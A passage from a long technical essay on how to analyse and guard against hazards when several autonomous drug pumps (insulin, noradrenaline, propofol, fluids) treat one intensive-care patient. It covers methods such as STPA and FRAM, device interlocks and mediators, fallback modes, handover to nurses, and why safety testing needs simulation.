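Analysts could instead limit how many treatments change at once. If no more than two of the six have changed recently, the 729 combinations fall to 73 and the table to 292 rows. This limit would be sensible if the changes were independent, but a single event on a ward often causes several. When a patient recovers overnight, staff may be reducing the noradrenaline and may have stopped the steroid by the time a nurse turns off the feed for a scan. All three changes reduce the need for insulin, but the limit would exclude this combination. Analysts could include it by building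 the list from ward events, such as a trip to the scanner.

Grouping treatments by their effects shortens the table further. Osborne and Hawkins recommend monitoring the variable that matters rather than its causes. For example, a robot should detect whether its lens is obscured, but it doesn't need to detect rain. For insulin, the six co-treatments might reduce to how much sugar the patient is receiving and how strongly the patient responds to insulin. With three states for each of these two variables and four decisions, the table would have 36 rows. But the grouping loses differences in timing, such as whether a drug takes minutes or hours to act. It also omits effects that bypass both variables, such as a contaminated blood sample.

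The manufacturer can also narrow the permitted conditions of use. Excluding patients on steroids would cut the original table to 972 rows. However, a doctor could still give a steroid in an emergency, so the pump would still need a safe response to conditions outside its model.

### Starting from the work on the ward

An analysis that uses decision tables starts with the pump. The University of York's SAM project also tried three methods that start with clinical work: FRAM, SHERPA and NHS Digital's SMART approach, which uses bow-tie diagrams.

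Furniss and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how infusion work varies in intensive care, for example when staff give a drug before it is prescribed or double-check it more or less thoroughly. Analysts describe each function's inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then look at how ordinary variation in one function affects the others. Furniss and colleagues did not label the variations good or bad, because staff have to adapt to conflicting demands. Analysts can therefore use FRAM to find harm that involves no error. Suppose a nurse stops the feed on time, the scanner is running late, and the next bag of feed has not arrived when the patient returns. Each event is unremarkable, but together they could leave a patient on insulin without food for three hours. FRAM does not give the likelihood of such a sequence.

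The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) is used to predict mistakes in the individual steps of a task. *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* describes the procedure. Participants classify each step, for example as an action or a check, and choose the errors that could occur from a fixed list, which includes doing something at the wrong time or to the wrong object. They then rate each error's likelihood and seriousness, and suggest remedies. In that study, seven people applied SHERPA to pharmacy dispensing in three sessions of 57 to 85 minutes.

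An infusion could take longer to analyse because giving a medication can involve 80 to 200 steps, according to *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study at a veterinary hospital. An analyst using SHERPA would readily see that a nurse might forget to record that the feed had stopped, but would be less likely to find the three-hour gap, because nobody in that sequence made a mistake.

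A bow-tie diagram has a hazard at its centre, such as insulin running at the full rate without a feed. Causes are on the left, consequences are on the right, and barriers lie on the lines connecting them to the hazard. A data link from the feed pump is a barrier before the hazard, while a low-glucose alarm and a dose of glucose are barriers after it. The diagram can show when several barriers depend on one person. If the link fails, the nurse who should have updated the record may also be the one who has to hear the alarm and give the glucose while moving the patient onto a scanner table. Analysts have to know about a hazard before they can draw a bow-tie for it, so the method is better for checking protection against known hazards than for finding new ones.

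### Unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats both people and machines as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. Analysts diagram these links and consider four ways each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time. The analysts then look for causes, such as missing feedback or outdated information about the patient. In the example of the stopped feed, the command "maintain 5 units an hour" continues for too long because the pump receives no information about the feed.

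Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a learned insulin-dosing system that was still at the research stage. They first looked at the learning program, the pump and the glucose monitor. They found 17 ways that four control actions could be unsafe and traced them to seven kinds of cause, all in the device or its design, including a badly designed scoring rule, a faulty sensor and damaged tubing.

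Widening the analysis to include physicians and caregivers revealed different problems, such as physicians prescribing the system for unsuitable patients or caregivers misreading its alerts. None of the causes identified involves a second drug. STPA could have included a second drug, but analysts are unlikely to find hazards outside the boundary they set for the analysis.

Traditional STPA does not usually consider changes to a system, such as retraining, that outpace its safeguards. Rismani and colleagues add these as a type of cause. The insulin pump in the running example keeps adjusting its own rule at the bedside, so a decision table completed before approval could gradually stop matching the rule in use.

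These methods are more useful together. FRAM can supply realistic scenarios for a decision table, STPA can identify the missing information behind a bad decision, and a bow-tie can then show how well the ward is protected against that decision.

### Several autonomous systems at one bedside

The insulin pump's domain model can include the noradrenaline controller, but SACE does not explicitly cover the additional problems that arise when autonomous systems collaborate. Osborne and colleagues also leave groups of robots and simultaneous decisions to future work.

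Separate decision tables for each system are not enough to find hazards like the feedback loop between the fluid and propofol controllers. Giving fluid when blood pressure is low would count as safe in one table, and giving more propofol when sedation is too light would count as safe in the other. The harm comes from repeating the two decisions in turn, which neither table describes. A joint table would put the decisions side by side but would not show the doses growing with each cycle. Analysts would have to trace how each decision affects the next, and would probably need a simulation to find out how far the doses climb.

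It can also be unclear who should meet a safety requirement. Three of the 32 requirements in the robot study applied to the building's management system, which the robots already communicated with to open doors and use the lift. That system had to enforce lower speeds near permanent blind corners, for example. An insulin pump manufacturer may conclude that feed pumps should report when they stop, but it cannot make another company add that function.

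The SAM project recommends analysing hazards at the level of the clinical pathway or clinical system. A hospital is well placed to do this because it knows which pumps it owns, how its pharmacy dilutes noradrenaline and when its nurses stop feeds. It also has fewer product combinations to consider. If three companies make each of the other three types of pump, the insulin pump's manufacturer has to allow for 27 sets of neighbouring devices, while a hospital that buys one model of each type has to analyse only one set.

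In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) show how much work STPA takes. They applied it at Massachusetts General Hospital to a form of radiotherapy in which staff make a new treatment plan from a scan taken during the session. The equipment and software came from several companies. A core team of seven met for an hour a month for a year and spent several hours on the analysis between meetings. They identified 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe.

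Most of the unsafe actions came from interactions between staff and the system, not from system failures. Many involved transferring information between different companies' products or doing manual steps that the mix of products required. The most common causes were distraction or accidental omission (20%), rushing (17%) and poor training (16%).

The team shortened the list to 239 unsafe actions by setting aside 257 that existing checks were designed to detect. This is reasonable where the checks are dependable. In intensive care, nurses sometimes delay or skip a double check when the unit is busy, so the same rule could remove a hazard from the list even though the check for it is not always done.

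The hospital introduced measures such as special credentials for staff and a team meeting before each treatment. Foote and colleagues could not measure whether these reduced errors, because the workflow and the analysis were changing at the same time. They also describe another group that analysed the same radiotherapy system in advance, using a different method, and then compared its predictions with a year of reported events. Some predicted problems did not apply, and the analysis missed several failures that occurred.

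Pumps would be harder to analyse than radiotherapy. The radiotherapy products mostly pass data from one to the next, and a team of five runs each treatment, whereas the pumps all act on one body at the same time, often with one nurse present. A hospital team could use STPA to discover that two controllers both respond to blood pressure. To judge the danger, the team would need to know how fast each controller responds and its dose limits, which manufacturers may regard as confidential. If manufacturers disclosed these details, along with each pump's domain model and inputs, hospital-level analysis could fill much of the gap that SACE leaves. The hospital would also have to redo part of the analysis whenever a manufacturer updated a pump's software.

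## Safeguards that act while the pumps are running

A hazard analysis can show that stopping a tube feed while insulin keeps running is dangerous, but nurses will still have to stop feeds. The patient with sepsis therefore also needs protection during treatment. This protection comes from connecting the devices, from programs that block or adjust unsafe doses, and from a well-planned return of control to the nurse.

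### Connecting the devices

The insulin pump would be safer if the feed pump reported when it stopped. The Integrated Clinical Environment is a standard design for connecting the devices around a patient so they can exchange such reports. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* (Zhao and Yang, 2017) describes the devices as connected through a network to a supervisor, a program that can also consult the patient's medical records. The system runs in rounds of fixed length. In each round, the devices report their status, and the supervisor uses the reports to calculate commands and sends them out.

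A supervisor can enforce an interlock, a rule that blocks one action until another has happened. During airway surgery, for example, a laser can start a fire in the oxygen from a ventilator, so the supervisor has to reduce the flow before the laser comes on. It must also restore the flow afterwards, or the patient may die.

Devices can sometimes coordinate by sharing their state instead of commanding each other. *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, Ayoub and colleagues, 2016) discusses X-rays during surgery, when staff pause the ventilator so that moving lungs don't blur the image. Patients have died because nobody restarted it. The X-ray machine could pause and restart the ventilator automatically, but Lee and colleagues consider it safer for the ventilator to report where it is in the breathing cycle and for the X-ray machine to take the picture in the short gap between breaths. This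 requires tighter timing, but the patient keeps breathing if a message is lost. The same reasoning favours a feed pump that reports its state over an insulin pump that controls the feed.

Products from different companies need a common language for these reports, and the IEEE 11073 standards for service-oriented device connectivity (SDC) provide one. ISO/IEEE (2020) specifies an architecture and protocol for exchanging data and safely controlling bedside devices. A companion IEEE standard describes the participants in such a network and uses shared codes for what each item means, so a receiving device can distinguish a glucose reading from a potassium reading.

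The IEEE (2024) base standard for SDC devices states that implementing the protocol, which lets devices communicate, is "not sufficient" to demonstrate the safety of functions that several devices perform together. It introduces sets of requirements so that manufacturers know what to expect of other companies' products and can carry out their own risk management. A related IEEE (2024) standard sets such requirements for devices that exchange measurements.

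Sending commands to a pump requires more care than reading its measurements. IEEE has a separate project, 11073-10703, on external control by other network participants. If a pump's manufacturer permits no external control, a supervisor can only read the pump's data and warn staff. A cautious manufacturer might let a supervisor stop a painkiller or lower its rate, but never raise it.

A connected device can report only what it detects. A feed pump can report that its motor has stopped, but it may not detect that the tube has slipped out of the patient's stomach. No device will report a steroid that a doctor injects by hand.

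### When messages are late or lost

The 2026 review *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* lists what a blood pressure controller needs from its connections, including acknowledged messages, consistent units and synchronised time stamps. Insulin pumps need the same. A glucose of 8.0 mmol/L is 144 mg/dL, so a program that confused the units would calculate the dose from a value wrong by a factor of 18. If glucose is falling by 0.1 mmol/L a minute, a 20-minute-old reading is 2 mmol/L too high.

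Zhao and Yang build on an earlier design for coping with lost messages. The supervisor sends each device a list of commands for the next few rounds. A device that receives no new list works through the old one and then switches to its fail-safe mode. With five-minute rounds and a list of 3, 2 and 1 units an hour, an insulin pump would run at each rate for five minutes before switching to its fail-safe mode.

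A message that reaches only some of the devices is more dangerous. If the supervisor tells the ventilator to cut the oxygen and the laser to fire in the same round, the laser might receive its command while the ventilator misses its own. Zhao and Yang consider it intractable to guarantee that both commands arrive on time over an imperfect network, so they send the commands in separate rounds. The supervisor tells the ventilator to cut the oxygen, waits for an acknowledgement, and only then allows the laser to fire.

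A supervisor could use the same method to deepen sedation, by raising noradrenaline before propofol. However, the pump's acknowledgement confirms only that the pump has changed its rate. In the earlier example of a shared line with 1 mL of dead volume, the stronger noradrenaline mixture took nearly three minutes to reach the patient. The supervisor would have to allow for that delay or wait for the blood pressure to respond.

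The supervisor can also fail. Zhao and Yang propose running 3f + 1 copies of it to tolerate f faulty ones. With four copies, the system can tolerate one fault, and a device acts on a command only when at least two copies have sent it. This protects against broken hardware and some cyberattacks, but not against a mistake in the supervisor's rules, because every copy would send the same wrong command.

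The design would also be awkward on a ward, because a copy issues no new commands unless it has a status report from every device. If one sensor came unplugged while staff turned the patient, all the pumps would start working through their old lists. A practical version would need rules for continuing without the less important devices.

### Stopping a painkiller pump in time

The best-studied interlock protects a patient who is recovering from surgery and breathing without a ventilator. The patient presses a button for a dose of an opioid painkiller. Too much opioid can stop the patient's breathing, so the pump limits the number of doses. Lee and colleagues explain that the limits fail if staff misprogram the pump, load the wrong concentration or overestimate the dose the patient can tolerate, or if someone other than the patient presses the button.

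In the interlock, a pulse oximeter on the patient's finger measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying. When the level drops below an alarm threshold, the supervisor stops the pump. Mangharam and Pappas, in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, present an analysis of whether it would stop in time, with these worst-case delays:

| Source of delay | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | 1 s |
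| Network | 0.5 s |
| Supervisor | 0.2 s |
| Pump's response to the command | 0.1 s |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2 s |
| Drug taking effect in the patient | 10 s |
| Total | 13.8 s |

The total must be no longer than t_crit, the shortest time in which a patient could go from the alarm threshold to a critical oxygen level. In their simple patient model, oxygen falls quickly at first and then levels off, which gives

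t_crit = (1/k) × ln[(S₁ − S_min) ÷ (S₂ − S_min)]

where S₁ is the alarm threshold, S₂ the critical level, S_min the level at which oxygen would settle, and k the speed of the fall. Take invented values of 90%, 85% and 70%, with k at 1/60 per second. Then t_crit is 60 × ln(20/15), or 17.3 seconds, and the interlock has 3.5 seconds to spare. If this patient's oxygen fell one and a half times as fast, t_crit would be 11.5 seconds and the pump would stop too late.

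The analysis used simulation to estimate the timings and a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a model, to verify the interlock. Among other properties, the model checker checked that the patient never reaches the critical region and that the pump stops once oxygen enters the alarm region. This is strong evidence about the interlock's logic, but it depends on the patient model. The 10-second figure looks optimistic because an opioid such as morphine can keep depressing breathing for many minutes after the last dose.

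An earlier warning would help more than a faster network. A hospital team that tested monitored painkiller pumps for six months from June 2004 found that carbon dioxide in the patient's breath showed trouble before pulse oximetry did, according to the APSF Newsletter (2012). The hospital then required carbon dioxide monitoring with every such pump. But AHRQ PSNet's *PCA Overdose* describes breathing monitors on ordinary wards as often expensive or prone to false alarms, and each false alarm would cut off the painkiller of someone in pain.

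A stop command is also useless if the network loses it. Mangharam and Pappas propose that the supervisor give the pump permission to run for a limited time. If messages stop arriving, the permission expires and the pump stops. The permission must be short because the network might fail just after the pump receives one. If it lasts T seconds, the worst-case delay becomes 13.8 + T seconds, so in the invented example T can be at most 3.5 seconds. With such a short permission, the pump would stop whenever the network dropped a few messages, which may be acceptable for a painkiller but not for noradrenaline.

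### Adjusting doses to stay within a shared limit

An interlock either allows a drug or stops it. Controllers that interfere with each other, such as the fluid and propofol controllers that can drive up each other's doses, need a safeguard that can adjust doses. One option is a mediator, a program between the controllers and their pumps that changes a requested dose only when that dose would endanger the patient.

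The mediator needs a mathematical definition of safety. Let x stand for the patient's condition and h(x) for the distance from a limit, so that the patient is within the safe set when h(x) ≥ 0. The mediator then allows only doses that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the patient is to the limit, the more slowly they may approach it. Suppose the limit is a blood pressure of 65 mmHg, so that h = pressure − 65, and α is 0.1 per minute. At 75 mmHg, h is 10 and the pressure may fall by 1 mmHg a minute. At 67 it may fall by only 0.2, and at 65 it may not fall at all.

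If the condition always holds, h stays at or above its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If a patient's pressure starts at 75 mmHg and falls as fast as the rule allows, it is still 68.7 mmHg after ten minutes. A larger α lets the controllers work undisturbed for longer but leaves less room for error near the limit.

Among the doses that satisfy the rule, the mediator picks the pair closest to what the controllers requested. Suppose that, over the next few minutes,

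change in pressure per minute = 0.2F − 0.5D

where F is extra fluid and D extra propofol, in invented units. At 67 mmHg, the fluid controller requests 1 unit and the sedation controller requests 2. The pressure would then fall by 0.8 mmHg a minute, four times the permitted rate. The nearest permitted pair, counting a unit of either treatment equally, is about 1.4 units of fluid and 1.0 of propofol. The mediator halves the extra sedative and adds some fluid. A designer who gave more weight to changes in propofol would get a solution with more sedative and more fluid. That choice is clinical as well as mathematical, since someone has to judge whether light sedation or excess fluid would do this patient more harm.

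The guarantee fails if no available dose satisfies the rule. If the patient is bleeding and pressure is falling by 3 mmHg a minute, giving as much fluid as possible and stopping the propofol may not be enough. The mediator then has to call for help.

A dose limit can also disrupt the controllers it protects. When it reduces propofol, the patient remains too lightly sedated, and a controller that adds up its error over time keeps increasing the dose it requests. Once the limit no longer applies, the accumulated request could cause a surge of propofol. Designers can prevent this by sending the controller the dose the patient received, which requires a suitable connection to another company's pump.

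### A mediator for fluid and propofol

Yin and colleagues designed a mediator of this kind for patients who have lost blood. It limits cardiac output to at most 7 litres a minute and vascular resistance to at least 9 mmHg per litre a minute, instead of limiting blood pressure. Neither controller targets these two variables. The mediator cannot measure them directly, so it estimates them from blood pressure and the sedation index with a model of the circulation.

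In the model, fluid affects these variables sooner than propofol does because it acts on the circulation directly, while propofol must first spread through the body. Yin and colleagues added a short artificial lag to the fluid so that one calculation could adjust both doses.

They also added a guide that moves the patient through easier intermediate targets one at a time. It uses simulations to map how likely patients are to reach each combination of pressure and sedation safely. If the controllers' next requests would break a safety limit, the guide returns to the previous target and stays there. One patient started at a pressure of 77 mmHg and a sedation index of 93, with targets of 90 mmHg and 60. Only half of simulated patients could reach those targets safely, and this patient got only as far as a target that 90% of simulated patients could reach safely.

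The researchers tested the system in 100 virtual patients. Each controller was safe in all 100 when used alone. When the controllers ran together without the mediator, they broke a limit in 50 patients. Adding the mediator kept 39 of those 50 within the limits.

| In the 50 patients who were unsafe without mediation | Without the mediator | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pressure error | 0 mmHg | −5 mmHg |
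| Typical error in the sedation index | 0 | 1.3 |
| Average highest cardiac output | 8.5 L/min | 6.3 L/min |
| Average lowest vascular resistance | 9.4 | 11.9 |

The mediator protected the circulation by allowing slightly lower pressure and slightly lighter sedation than the targets. The unmediated controllers hit both targets, so a clinician looking only at those would have preferred them. In patients who were safe without the mediator, it made almost no difference.

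Yin and colleagues attribute all 11 failures to differences between the patient and the mediator's model. The breaches were small, and none occurred when the model's values were correct. But the virtual patients were built from the same equations as the mediator's model, so they differed from it only in numerical values. A real patient may respond in ways the equations leave out.

Sepsis, for example, relaxes the blood vessels, an effect that the model for bleeding patients does not include. A septic patient with a pressure of 65 mmHg and a cardiac output of 8 litres a minute has a resistance of about 8, which puts the patient outside both limits before treatment starts. The mediator's equations assume a patient who starts inside those limits. The mediator would need a different model and different limits before anyone could consider it for the patient with four pumps.

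Simple rules are easier to inspect. *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisor that coordinates an automatic tourniquet and a fluid controller for injured soldiers. The supervisor stops the bleeding from the limb first and then starts fluid. It then checks every 15 seconds whether the tourniquet has loosened or blood pressure has dropped below 85 mmHg, and restarts the relevant device if so.

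The team tested five scenarios, three times each, on a bench with circulating water and a silicone arm. Stopping a bleed and replacing lost fluid both raise the pressure, so these treatments are easier to combine than fluid and propofol. A set of rules could become hard to manage if each treatment made the other less effective.

### Predicting a hazard from the pump's next command

A monitor watches a controller's commands and steps in when one looks dangerous. It can be much simpler than the controller, which makes it easier to verify. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for automated insulin delivery in type 1 diabetes. The monitor reads glucose and the insulin still active in the body, calculates how each is changing, and checks the controller's next command against 12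 rules. One rule forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target and falling, and active insulin is above a threshold and rising.

Experts wrote the form of the rules, and a program learned the thresholds for each patient from simulations with deliberate faults. The researchers used 20 virtual patients in two simulators, with 8,820 faulty runs in each. Each run simulated about 12 hours without meals or exercise. Without a monitor, 34% of the runs in one simulator and 39% in the other became hazardous.

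The monitor missed at most 2% of hazards and gave about two hours' warning on average. Its false alarm rate was around 1% or less per five-minute reading, but a run has 150 readings, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 10% to 12% of hazard-free runs. Even a rate of 0.1% per reading would produce false alarms in 14% of runs if the errors were independent. The rate per run is more useful to a hospital. At 10% per 12-hour run, a 16-bed unit with a monitored insulin pump at every bed would get about three false alarms a day, which is manageable if the unit's other alarms are under control.

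Zhou and colleagues also let the monitors correct insulin delivery. When a monitor predicted low glucose, it stopped the insulin, and when it predicted high glucose, it set delivery to a fixed maximum rate.

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' rules with learned thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree learned from data | 40.3% | 227 |
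| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Prediction from a glucose model | 4.3% | 123 |

The decision tree gave the longest warning but prevented fewer hazards than the rules, and its false alarms caused far more new hazards. Prevention is harder than prediction partly because an insulin pump cannot raise glucose. A warning that also reached a nurse who could give glucose might prevent more than 54% of hazards.

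The learned thresholds did not transfer well between patients. For three patients, Zhou and colleagues found that 0% to 2% of hazards were missed with personal thresholds and 21% to 28% with thresholds learned from other people. They suggest setting each person's thresholds by collecting several days of data or running simulations. Collecting days of data is too slow for a patient with sepsis, who needs protection from the first hour. A learned threshold may also be wrong two days later if the infection improves or a doctor starts a steroid.

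The monitor also depends on correct glucose readings. If an infusion of noradrenaline in glucose solution contaminates the blood samples, the controller and the monitor receive the same false reading. The monitor might even give insulin at the maximum rate to correct an apparent shortage. An independent measurement from another site would protect against this, but a second program using the same sensor would not.

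### Recognising the limit of the permitted conditions

Under the conditions it was built for, a monitor can check whether a dose is safe, but it may be of little use when those conditions no longer hold. Stage 7 of SACE, the York guidance, covers systems that leave the conditions set out in their operational domain model.

Conditions may change without warning, or the system may miss the boundary because it is vague or the sensors are slow. Even if the system recognises the boundary, nobody may be available to take over, or the handover may take too long. Hawkins and colleagues accept that in some of these cases it may be safest for the system to continue automatically for a time.

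Suppose an insulin pump's model excludes patients on steroids, and a doctor gives one in an emergency. The pump has no steroid sensor, and the patient's record may be out of date. The pump could instead use an indirect sign, such as an unexplained rise in the insulin needed to hold glucose steady. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that uses the setting of its automatic wipers to detect excessive rain. This is acceptable because the wipers reach their rapid setting before the rain reaches the car's limit. The rise in insulin is a less reliable sign because a worsening infection would also cause it, and stopping the patient's feed when the steroid is given could hide it.

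Designers can compensate for slow or noisy measurements by working to a stricter limit. A pump that is safe for patients who need up to 10 units of insulin an hour might use 8 as its limit. To avoid repeatedly switching in and out of automatic control, it could resume only after the rate has stayed below 6 for an hour. Snider and colleagues' fluid controller had this switching problem. It pumps at the maximum rate if it detects a suspected bleed, which it does when pressure takes at least twice as long as expected to rise. With a simulated bleed of 240 mL a minute, it kept switching in and out of this mode, so its behaviour varied from one test to the next.

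SACE distinguishes four states, according to whether the system is inside its permitted conditions and whether it is operating automatically:

| | Inside the permitted conditions | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| The pump sets the dose | Normal automatic treatment | An unplanned steroid, with the pump still adjusting insulin |
| A nurse sets the dose | The nurse has taken over for a scan | The nurse is managing insulin after the steroid |

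Developers have to examine every possible move between these states. Hawkins and colleagues say that a system should never start automatic operation while outside its operating conditions. On a ward, this could easily happen if a nurse switched the pump back to automatic after a scan without knowing about the steroid. The pump could display a question about new drugs, but a nurse who had not heard about the steroid would give the wrong answer. A direct link to the medication record would help if the doctor had entered the steroid there.

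Developers must then define a minimum-risk strategy, which is what the system will do if it leaves its permitted conditions. A submersible that has gone too deep can rise to a safe depth, but the insulin pump cannot reverse the steroid's effects. Its strategy has to reduce the danger until someone takes over or the drug wears off. Hawkins and colleagues also require developers to show that the system will carry out the strategy, and to document which risks the people affected are prepared to accept.

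### Why stopping a pump may be dangerous

Stopping is a reasonable fail-safe mode for the painkiller pump, because pain is less dangerous than an overdose. Mangharam and Pappas note that automated glucose control has "no trivial fail-safe mode", since both high and low glucose can harm the patient. The same problem affects the other pumps at this bedside.

| Pump | What may happen if it stops | A possible fallback |
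|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline | Blood pressure collapses within minutes | Hold the last reliable rate and call for help immediately |
| Propofol | The patient wakes while on the ventilator | Hold the last reliable level and alert the nurse |
| Insulin | Glucose climbs over the following hours | Run at a reduced rate for a limited time, with manual glucose tests |
| Fluids | Pressure may fall, and drugs in a shared line slow down | Run at a low fixed rate |

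An interruption to noradrenaline leaves the least time to respond, because less than a quarter of the drug remains five minutes after it stops reaching the patient. Stopping the fluid can have a similar effect if it shares a line with the noradrenaline.

The propofol system in the pilot study *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* suspends automatic control when the quality of the brain signal drops below 50%. An alarm alerts the nurse, and the pump keeps propofol at its most recent target level so that a loose electrode does not wake the patient. Automatic control resumes when the signal improves.

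Holding the last dose is not always safe, though. If the sensor had been giving false readings for ten minutes before the fault became obvious, the pump would hold a dose based on those readings. A noradrenaline controller might have reached its maximum rate because of a kinked line, and holding that rate after a nurse straightened the line would be dangerous. A pump could instead return to its average rate from a period when the readings were reliable, subject to an upper limit. Even that rate may be wrong if the patient's condition has since changed, so a pump should run at any fixed fallback rate only for a limited time, while someone is on the way to the patient.

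Fallbacks also interact, so someone has to choose them for all the pumps together. If the network fails, a mediator that coordinates the fluid and propofol controllers can no longer adjust their doses. If both controllers went back to working independently, the conflict that the mediator was meant to prevent would return. It would be safer for both to hold modest fixed rates. But if the fluid controller held its rate while the propofol controller kept adjusting, blood pressure could fall with nothing to correct it.

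These measures are still largely at the planning stage for blood pressure control. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* reports that automatic control is technically feasible but needs further validation, regulatory steps and engineering safeguards before clinical use.

### Handing control to a nurse

Every fallback in the table depends on someone taking over. The University of York's guidance breaks handover into four decisions: when, to whom, with what information and how. Its example is an insulin pump that predicts it will be unable to control a patient's glucose. The pump puts an alert on the electronic record, sounds an alarm and signals the nurse to take over. The nurse can then review the reason for the handover, the doses so far and the pump's projection.

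The alert has to come before the situation is urgent. Suppose glucose is 8.0 mmol/L and falling by 0.1 a minute, and it must not go below 4.0. Staff need 15 minutes to respond, and insulin already in the body keeps glucose falling at the same speed for another 20. Then

latest alert level = 4.0 + 0.1 × (15 + 20) = 7.5 mmol/L

Glucose will reach 7.5 in five minutes, so the alert must sound by then. At 7.5, glucose is just below the target range of 7.8 to 10.0, and a nurse who looks only at the number may dismiss the alert as false. The message should therefore include how fast glucose is falling and when it is predicted to reach 4.0.

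Small errors can use up the five minutes. If the readings are five minutes old, glucose is already 7.5 mmol/L when the screen shows 8.0. A sensor that reads 0.5 mmol/L too high has the same effect. If glucose is falling by 0.2 mmol/L a minute, the alert must come by 11.0, so an alert at 8.0 is 15 minutes late. The pump should reduce the insulin immediately without waiting for the nurse, who may also need to give glucose.

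The 15 minutes must include time for the nurse to understand the situation as well as walk to the bedside. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. Unlike a driver, who can see the road ahead, a nurse may have to find out why the insulin rate has tripled, whether the feed is running and what another nurse did during the break. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, so the handover should not depend on a nurse noticing the problem unprompted.

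*To whom* an alert goes is a practical question because nurses take breaks and accompany patients to scans. An alert could go first to the bedside nurse and then, if nobody acknowledges it within three minutes, to the nurse in charge. Those three minutes count towards the 15 minutes. An acknowledgement should also mean that the person is able to act, since a nurse may silence an alarm from across the room without taking over.

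When the pump hands over control, it should show the nurse what they need for the next decision. For insulin, that includes the current rate, recent doses, the insulin still active, the glucose trend and the reason for the handover. The pump should also show what it has no data on, such as feeding or steroids, because these may explain the problem. Without this context, a nurse may override a safe decision. For example, if the pump has cut the insulin because the feed has stopped, a nurse who sees only that glucose is 11 may raise the rate again. Hawkins and colleagues list such unsafe overrides among the main risks of handover.

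They also warn about confusion over who has authority. If the nurse thinks the pump is still adjusting the insulin while the pump is waiting for instructions, nobody is controlling the dose. The pump could keep running its fallback until the nurse explicitly accepts control, then clearly display that it has stopped adjusting the dose. If both could change the rate at once, each might correct for the same fall in glucose, and the combined correction would be too large.

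Handing control back to the pump needs similar care. A nurse may have given 4 units of insulin by hand while the pump was in manual mode. If the pump resumes without a record of that dose, it will underestimate the insulin still active and may give too much. It should prompt staff to enter any manual doses before it restarts, and begin with narrower limits in case the entries are incomplete.

Handover is hardest when it involves all the pumps at once. If the network fails, each pump considered separately may meet its 15-minute allowance, but all of them will alert the same nurse. If each takes five minutes to sort out, the nurse will not start on the fourth until 15 minutes have passed, which is too long to leave the noradrenaline pump unattended. The system could alert the nurse to the noradrenaline pump first while the others run their fallbacks, but the hospital would still need enough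 staff nearby to take over the other pumps before those fallbacks became unsafe.

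## Testing a pump together with other devices and staff

A fallback that looks sound in the design can still fail when the feed has stopped, the network is down and the nurse is in the scanner room. Developers therefore have to test the pumps together, and with staff, before patients depend on them. Counting failures while the pumps are used on a ward takes far too long when the failures are rare.

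### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an insulin pump has a chance p of failing dangerously on any one day, and that days are independent. The chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so long a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 pump-days without a dangerous failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 pump-days. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pump-days without a failure. That is not an especially strict standard, because at that rate a 16-bed unit with a pump at every bed would still have a dangerous failure about every 20 months. The same unit would need just over five years to collect the 30,000 pump-days, and a single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

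A patient who responds poorly to insulin today will probably do so tomorrow, so one patient's days are not independent. If all of one patient's days were alike, the test would need 30,000 patients, which is 23 years of admissions for a unit that treats 1,300 a year.

Dangerous days are also rare in ordinary use. Suppose that on 2% of days a nurse stops the feed while a steroid is wearing off. Then 30,000 days include 600 with this combination, and having no failures on those 600 shows only that the pump fails on fewer than 1 in 200 such days. To observe the combination 30,000 times, the hospital would need 1.5 million ordinary days, or about 257 years on this unit. A software update could make much of the earlier record irrelevant.

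Developers can avoid the wait by simulating the combination. A computer that simulates one patient-day per second could run 30,000 days in which feeding stops as steroids wear off in under nine hours. The resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to simulated patients. If the model is wrong about how 1 real patient in 100 responds, even a test with no failures cannot support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, because the runs don't show how the pump would treat that patient.

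Evidence for the model therefore becomes part of the evidence for the pump. The most useful evidence comes from comparing the model's predictions with measurements its builders did not use, taken from patients or animals receiving the treatments together. Yin and colleagues' fluid and propofol model still lacks this evidence.

### From virtual patients to real pumps

*Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers test fluid controllers. They start with computer simulation, then attach real hardware to an artificial patient, and move on to tests in animals, healthy volunteers and finally patients. Simulation makes it practical to test thousands of combinations, and researchers have used it to find that fluid and propofol controllers can drive up each other's doses. But it leaves out the hardware, so it cannot reveal a slow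 motor or a pump that misreads a command.

The US Army Institute of Surgical Research has built an artificial circulatory system for testing controllers that treat bleeding. A pump drives water round a loop and past a pressure sensor. The loop connects to containers whose shape makes the pressure change roughly as it does in a pig when blood is added or removed. Two more pumps simulate infusion and bleeding by adding and removing water.

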